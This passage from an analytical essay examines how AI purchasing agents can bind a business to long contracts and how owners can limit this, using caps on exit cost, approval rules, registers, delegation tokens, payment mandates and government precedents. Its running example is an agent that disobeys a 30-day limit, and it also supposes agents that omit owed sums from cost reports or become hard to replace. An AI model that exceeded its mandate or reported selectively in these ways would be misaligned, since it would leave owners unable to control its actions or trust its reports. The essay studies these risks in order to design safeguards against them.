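If an agent did have such a motive, it would lack the main restraint in the model, which is that managers who own shares bear part of the loss when they overinvest. Software owns nothing, so it would bear none of the loss. Kolt doubts more generally that principals can control AI agents by designing incentives for them.

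The agent's vendor has a motive closer to the manager's, because it collects fees for as long as the importer renews. Shleifer and Vishny mention a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can understand. A vendor could do much the same by storing the importer's records in a format only its own software can read, which would raise H even if the agent behaved perfectly.

Obligations can also build up without any such motive. Suppose suppliers charge $1,150 a month for a service that the importer can cancel monthly, or $1,000 a month on a twelve-month contract. An agent told to reduce costs has an obvious reason to choose the longer contract each time. With twelve contracts running, its monthly report shows a saving of $1,800. Unless the importer has asked for it, the report may not include the $78,000 still to be paid.

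These cheap contracts raise E. They also raise H if the agent keeps poor records, because then nobody else knows what each supplier expects or when each contract renews. Without intending to, such an agent could become as hard to replace as a manager who planned to be.

Reviews can make agents that are expensive to replace more common among those that remain in use. Suppose 100 firms each lose $5,000 a year by keeping an agent instead of ending its mandate. At 50 of them, leaving or handing over the agent's obligations would cost $2,000, and at the other 50 it would cost $8,000. If every firm follows the rule, the first 50 end the mandate and the others renew it, so all the remaining agents are expensive to replace even though none of them tried to be.

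### The value of being able to commit

An importer might reply that an agent that can't make long commitments would be of little use. Suppliers give lower prices in return for a one-year commitment, and few good workers would leave a job for one that might end at the next review. Shleifer and Vishny accept that even unwritten understandings can benefit shareholders by helping a company keep its best employees and suppliers.

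This is a good reason to let an agent sign some long contracts, but whether one is worthwhile depends on how likely the importer is to change its plans. At the prices above, a year costs $12,000 on the long contract and $13,800 by the month. Suppose the importer will either need the service all year or stop after three months. If it stopped, it would still pay the full $12,000 on the long contract, but only $3,450 by the month. The long contract is cheaper on average if the chance of stopping is below about 17%.

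The owner probably knows more about that chance than the agent does. The owner may be thinking of selling the business, or may have undisclosed doubts about the agent. An agent that compares only the two prices treats the chance as zero.

Third parties could object that the rule lets a firm break a promise as long as it pays the exit cost. That cost can be much smaller than the other side's loss. Dismissing the worker in California, for example, might cost the importer nothing but leave the worker without pay for a month. An owner who thinks it wrong to impose that loss should add it to E, or rule out dismissal and compare only renewal and a handover.

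Neither choice requires the importer to keep the agent. The storage company wants its rent, the worker wants a job and the customers want their sofas repaired, and a person can arrange all three. A high handover cost is a greater risk to third parties, because an importer that can't meet its obligations without the agent may fail to meet them whenever the agent breaks down.

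## Limiting how far ahead an AI agent can commit

The importer's instruction to sign nothing longer than 30 days failed because the agent was able to disobey it and the storage company couldn't see it. A limit works better if software enforces it, and better still if suppliers know about it.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that instructions in ordinary language aren't reliable enough to be the only control on an agent, because a model can misread them and outsiders can trick it. They suggest having a model translate the owner's wishes into precise rules, which the owner would check and ordinary software would enforce. The importer could apply this idea by letting the agent negotiate contracts but not accept them. A simple program would send the acceptance, and only if the contract met the importer's limits. The program would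 also have to screen the agent's emails to suppliers, because an agent that can write freely can accept an offer in one sentence.

### Human approval for long commitments

The most direct limit is to bar the agent from making any commitment that could still bind the importer after the next review, unless the owner approves it. The rule should be based on when the importer's last duty ends, not on the length of the contract. Under this rule, the agent would have sent the storage contract to the owner on day 10, and the owner could have turned it down at no cost.

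The rule takes up the owner's time because many ordinary purchases involve some small duty that runs past the review, such as an invoice due in 60 days. An owner who has to approve all of them will probably develop what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue" and grant permission without a proper look. The importer could exempt commitments worth less than $500 in total. It would still lose some deals, because a storage company with one free unit may not wait until Monday for an answer.

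An owner who approves a contract carelessly can end up worse off than one who never saw it. If the agent signs without approval, the owner can dispute its authority. Once the owner approves the contract, the agent has actual authority and the owner can no longer make that argument.

The rule should explicitly cover job offers, public promises and automatic renewals. A 20-day contract that renews itself looks harmless when the agent signs it, but it can last longer than 20 days.

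### An exit clause in every long contract

The importer could let the agent sign longer contracts if each one has an exit clause. For the storage contract, a clause requiring three months' notice would only cut the expected exit cost from about $16,000 to $12,000, but it would protect the importer from owing the full $48,000 if the storage company found no new tenant.

Suppliers often charge more for this freedom. If the rule requires only "an exit clause", an agent could satisfy it with one that is nearly useless, such as a clause that lets the importer leave only in the first week of January or only after paying all the remaining rent. The importer should instead specify the longest notice period and the largest exit fee it will accept.

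Some commitments don't suit an exit clause. A promise of free repairs for three years is worth little to a customer if the importer can cancel it on a month's notice. The importer can instead limit how many such promises the agent makes.

### Why a $5,000 cap allows a $48,000 contract

Providers of shopping agents already use confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. But a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total obligation. Suppose the importer's agent can't pay more than $5,000 at a time. It could still commit the importer to twelve months' rent at $4,000 a month, a total of $48,000.

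| Limit | Amount that counts towards it on day 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 on each payment | $4,000 | The agent can sign |
| $5,000 a month on a recurring plan | $4,000 | The agent can sign |
| $10,000 on spending before the review | $0, because the storage term starts on day 30 | The agent can sign |
| $15,000 on total exit cost | Up to $48,000 | The agent can't sign |

The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a worked example from a draft standard for recording the terms of AI agents' deals, contains both kinds of limit. The buyer in the example lets its agent join recurring plans that cost up to $5,000 a month, but a person has to approve a $25,000 annual commitment because the total is above $10,000. Under these rules, the agent could agree to the storage contract itself if it classified the contract as a recurring plan, but would have to send it to the owner if it classified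 it as an annual commitment.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard announced in September 2025, has a similar gap if the user sets it up carelessly. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes separate limits on the size of each payment, the number of repeats and the total budget. An importer that allowed twelve monthly rent payments of up to $5,000 and set no total budget would have authorised up to $60,000. If it added a total budget of $5,000, the second month's payment would fail, but it would still owe the rent.

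A cap on total exit cost avoids this because it applies before the agent signs. The program adds up what the importer would have to pay to leave its existing contracts and the new one, and refuses the new contract if the total is above the cap. US federal agencies similarly record an obligation when they make a binding agreement, not when they pay the bill. Under a $15,000 cap, an agent trying to sign a $12,000 contract every month would have to wait nine months to sign its second, when only $3,000 of the first remained.

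The hard part is deciding what exit cost to enter. If the agent expects the storage company to find a new tenant within a month, it might enter $4,000, and the contract would pass. It is safer to enter the most the importer could owe, unless the contract itself fixes a lower figure. This will block some contracts that would have been cheap to leave. Other deals, like the onion contract the agents in Project Vend wanted to make, have no maximum cost, and the program should send those to the owner.

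### A register for the review

A register lists every obligation that outlasts the review period, so that the owner can read it before deciding on the mandate. The entry for the storage contract would give the storage company's name, the monthly rent, the end date, the last day for giving notice, the exit cost and where the importer keeps its signed copy. The agent can fill in each entry as it takes on the obligation, so the register takes little work to maintain.

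An agent that forgets its own orders, as the one at the Stockholm café did, will also leave them out of its register. The importer should therefore check the register against records that don't depend on the agent's memory, such as sent messages and bank payments. It could also write to its main suppliers every few months to ask what they believe it owes them, roughly as auditors do with a company's bank.

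Even with a perfect register, the owner learns about the storage contract only 20 days after the agent signed it. The register is more useful for preventing later mistakes, such as missing the deadline to stop an automatic renewal.

### A person who can take over

The importer can also name someone who can perform its obligations without the agent. That person needs the passwords, permission to spend money and some practice. Suppose the importer pays someone $250 to run the warehouse for one day a month, or $3,000 a year, and this reduces the handover cost from $20,000 to $5,000. Without that person, an importer ending the mandate would pay $16,000 to leave the storage contract, so the arrangement saves $11,000 if the mandate ends. It pays for itself if the chance of ending the mandate during the year is above about 27%, or somewhat less if the agent sometimes breaks down.

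This arrangement can easily fail in practice, because the named person may leave or may never have logged in. It also does not help an importer that no longer wants the storage space.

### How public bodies limit commitments

Governments have long had to deal with officials who could make commitments that bind their successors. The US Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit the government to pay money before Congress has appropriated it, unless another law allows it. Congress appropriates much of the money one year at a time, so the Act often works like a ban on commitments beyond the next review. An official who knowingly and willfully breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. An AI agent can't be imprisoned, which is another reason for the importer to enforce its limit with a program.

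In *Leiter v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that leases running for several years didn't bind the government after the first, because Congress had provided rent only for that year. For a lease to bind the government in a later year, Congress had to provide the rent and an authorised official had to choose to continue the lease. An importer with the same protection would owe nothing for any month after its review unless it chose to continue the lease.

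The landlord bears the risk of this freedom, because it may turn away other tenants and fit out a building for a long lease, then lose the tenant after a year. Congress has relaxed the rule for some purchases by letting agencies sign contracts for up to five years if they set aside money for the first year and for the likely cost of ending the contract early. If funding then stops, the supplier can receive a cancellation payment up to an agreed ceiling. The supplier therefore knows before it signs that the contract has an exit clause and a cap on the cost of exit.

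A cap that many suppliers share is harder to enforce against any one of them. In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), Congress had provided enough money to pay any single tribal contractor in full, but not all of them. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government had to pay each contractor in full, partly because a contractor can't be expected to track what an agency spends elsewhere. Similarly, if a supplier had been told that the importer's agent could commit $15,000 in total, the importer might struggle to escape a $12,000 contract by arguing that the agent had already used up the allowance with someone else.

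Under Australia's caretaker conventions, ministers avoid entering major contracts from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the election result is clear or a new government takes office. Under the federal government's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions*, whether a contract is major depends on its cost and on whether it is routine or politically contentious. If a contract can't wait, the minister can consult the opposition, and the department should include a clause that lets an incoming government end it. When a contract is delayed, a bidder may have to keep a team ready for weeks without knowing whether the work will come. The conventions are not law, so they don't release the government from a contract that a minister signs anyway.

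The importer could copy this by forbidding new long commitments in the last week of each term. Suppliers would have to wait a few days at most. But the agent signed the storage contract on day 10, well before such a freeze would have started. Governments also sign long contracts before a pre-election freeze begins. In September 2014, two months before a state election, the government of Victoria signed a contract for a Melbourne toll road that the opposition was campaigning against. The opposition won and abandoned the road, and the state's auditor-general put the cost of the project at more than A$1.1 billion.

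*Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) went further, holding that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative has no authority. Farmers in Idaho told the local committee of a government insurer that they were reseeding 400 of their 460 acres of wheat. The committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable. After a drought destroyed most of it, the insurer refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. The Supreme Court accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, but ruled for the insurer by five votes to four. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that farmers read the Federal Register, where the regulations appeared.

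The rule protects public money from officials' mistakes, and in this case the farmers bore the loss. A private importer gets no such protection. Extending the rule to AI agents would be even harder on suppliers than it was on the farmers, because the farmers could have looked up the regulations, while a storage company cannot look up the importer's private instructions. It would have to ask a person to confirm every long contract or charge more for the risk.

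### Showing the limit to suppliers

The importer has to tell suppliers about the limit on its agent, because a supplier that knows of the limit can't reasonably believe the agent has wider powers. The easiest way is a line at the foot of every email, warning that the agent can't agree to anything beyond the end of the month without the owner's confirmation. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, expect courts to consider what a company offering shopping agents to the public told third parties, including any disclaimers. The importer's mail system should add the line automatically so that the agent can't leave it out.

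A supplier's software may ignore a line of text. South and colleagues propose a delegation token, a digitally signed file in which the owner authorises a particular agent. The signature lets the supplier's computer detect a forgery. The token can state what the agent may do, and should carry an expiry time or the address of a service where suppliers can check whether the owner has cancelled it. The storage company can see from an expiry time that the mandate ends on day 30. If the importer ends the mandate early, on day 12, the storage company can learn this only by checking the cancellation service.

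In AP2, a signed file called a payment mandate authorises the payment, and another called a checkout mandate covers the purchase itself. The seller must check the checkout mandate before completing the sale. The checkout limits that AP2 defines cover the permitted sellers and goods, but not how long a contract may last. AP2's *Agent Authorization* does allow users to add new kinds of limit, and a seller's system must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as unmet. So the importer could add a rule against duties beyond day 30. A storage company whose system didn't recognise the rule would have to reject the mandate, and could then ask the owner to approve the contract directly.

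AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that a mandate for use in the owner's absence expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates last one hour. Early cancellation matters less when a mandate expires soon. Short mandates suit a single purchase better than a month of running a warehouse, during which the owner would have to keep signing new ones.

The Legal Context Protocol records which terms an agent accepted, but it doesn't block deals or make them enforceable. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* announced the standard in June 2026, with Google and IBM among its founding contributors. Before paying, an agent retrieves the seller's terms and uses them to compute a short code that would change if the terms did. The code goes into the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms, so either can later prove which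 version applied. The protocol's *Level 3* adds a signature with the date and time. In the importer's case, the standard would mainly help the storage company prove that the agent had accepted twelve months.

A limit on how far ahead its agent can commit could help the importer by narrowing the agent's actual authority. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* treats a buyer's written policy on what its agent may sign as the practical counterpart of actual authority. The same document warns suppliers that a signature alone doesn't settle every question of authority. A supplier that never sees the policy could still rely on apparent authority.

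EMVCo (2026), which maintains technical standards for card payments, has drafted "Intent Services", something closer to a live record that would let sellers and banks look up what a customer has authorised and the permission's current status. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with $300 a month for groceries, whose fourth purchase may exceed the limit even though the card still works. A shared record could catch this and also help with the problem in *Ramah*. But the proposal covers only card payments, and nobody has to adopt it.

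| Tool | What it can prove about the signing | Whether it can show that authority has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation token with an expiry time | The owner authorised this agent, within stated limits | Yes, on the planned date only |
| Delegation token with a cancellation service | The same | Yes, at any time, if the supplier checks |
| AP2 mandate with an expiry time | The purchase was within the user's limits | Yes, on the planned date only |
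| Legal Context Protocol signature | Who accepted which terms, and when | No |
| EMVCo's draft Intent Services | What the customer authorised | Yes, at any time, if the participants use it |

None of these tools undoes an existing contract, and a technical permission doesn't settle who is legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that a system permitted an agent to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a platform that follows Visa's rules for AI agents will probably avoid the card network's fines, but its customers can still claim that it exceeded the authority they gave.

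### The disputes to expect

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expect many such claims. According to the association's summary, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, their 2026 paper argues that courts will apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

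Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) introduces an interview with both of them and lists the disputes they discuss. Companies may learn that they have ratified contracts their agents made. The two sides may disagree about what an agent accepted, which a register and a saved copy of the terms would help settle. One error may also recur across thousands of deals and lead to a class action. If the same software missed the same exit clause for 1,000 firms and each had to pay $16,000, the claims would total $16 million.

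They also discuss payments that nobody can reverse, such as some made in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. If the agent paid a year's rent in advance this way to get a discount, the importer would have to recover its money from the storage company. That would leave it in a weaker position than if it could still withhold the rent.

McCormack's organisation sells arbitration and helps run the Legal Context Protocol, so it would gain if businesses followed the paper's advice to build new legal infrastructure now. The paper's concern about proof is still reasonable, because two AI agents can easily keep different records of the same negotiation.

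### What shorter commitments cost

The main objection to all these limits is that suppliers charge more for short contracts, and some refuse them. Suppose the storage company would rent the same space by the month for $4,600, which is 15% more than the monthly rent on a twelve-month contract. Over a full year, the importer would pay an extra $7,200. The twelve-month contract would have the lower rent, but leaving early would cost $16,000.

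Dividing $7,200 by $16,000 suggests that the monthly contract pays only if the chance of leaving is above 45%. That figure is too high, because an importer that leaves early also stops paying the premium. Let p be the chance that the importer leaves after m months, and suppose that otherwise it stays all year. If it leaves, the monthly contract saves it $16,000 less the $600 premium for each month it stayed. If it doesn't leave, the monthly contract costs it $7,200 more. The two contracts cost the same on average when

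p × (16,000 − 600m) = (1 − p) × 7,200

which gives

p = 7,200 / (23,200 − 600m)

| If the importer leaves, it does so after | Chance of leaving above which the monthly contract is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 32% |
| 3 months | 34% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 8 months | 39% |

So the monthly contract is worth its premium if the importer thinks it has more than about a one in three chance of leaving early. That threshold depends heavily on the storage company finding a new tenant within four months. If it found none, an importer that left after three months would owe the remaining nine months' rent, or $36,000, and the threshold would fall to about 17%. An importer that couldn't survive a $36,000 loss might sensibly pay the premium even below that threshold.

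The storage company may charge more to a tenant that seems likely to leave, or refuse a monthly contract altogether. The importer would lose some deals under a flat ban on long commitments, so it is better to let the owner approve exceptions.

The chance of leaving is probably highest when the agent is new and nobody knows how well it will run the warehouse. The importer could rent by the month for the first three months, for an extra $1,800, and then let the owner decide whether to sign for a year. By then, the space might no longer be available at $4,000.
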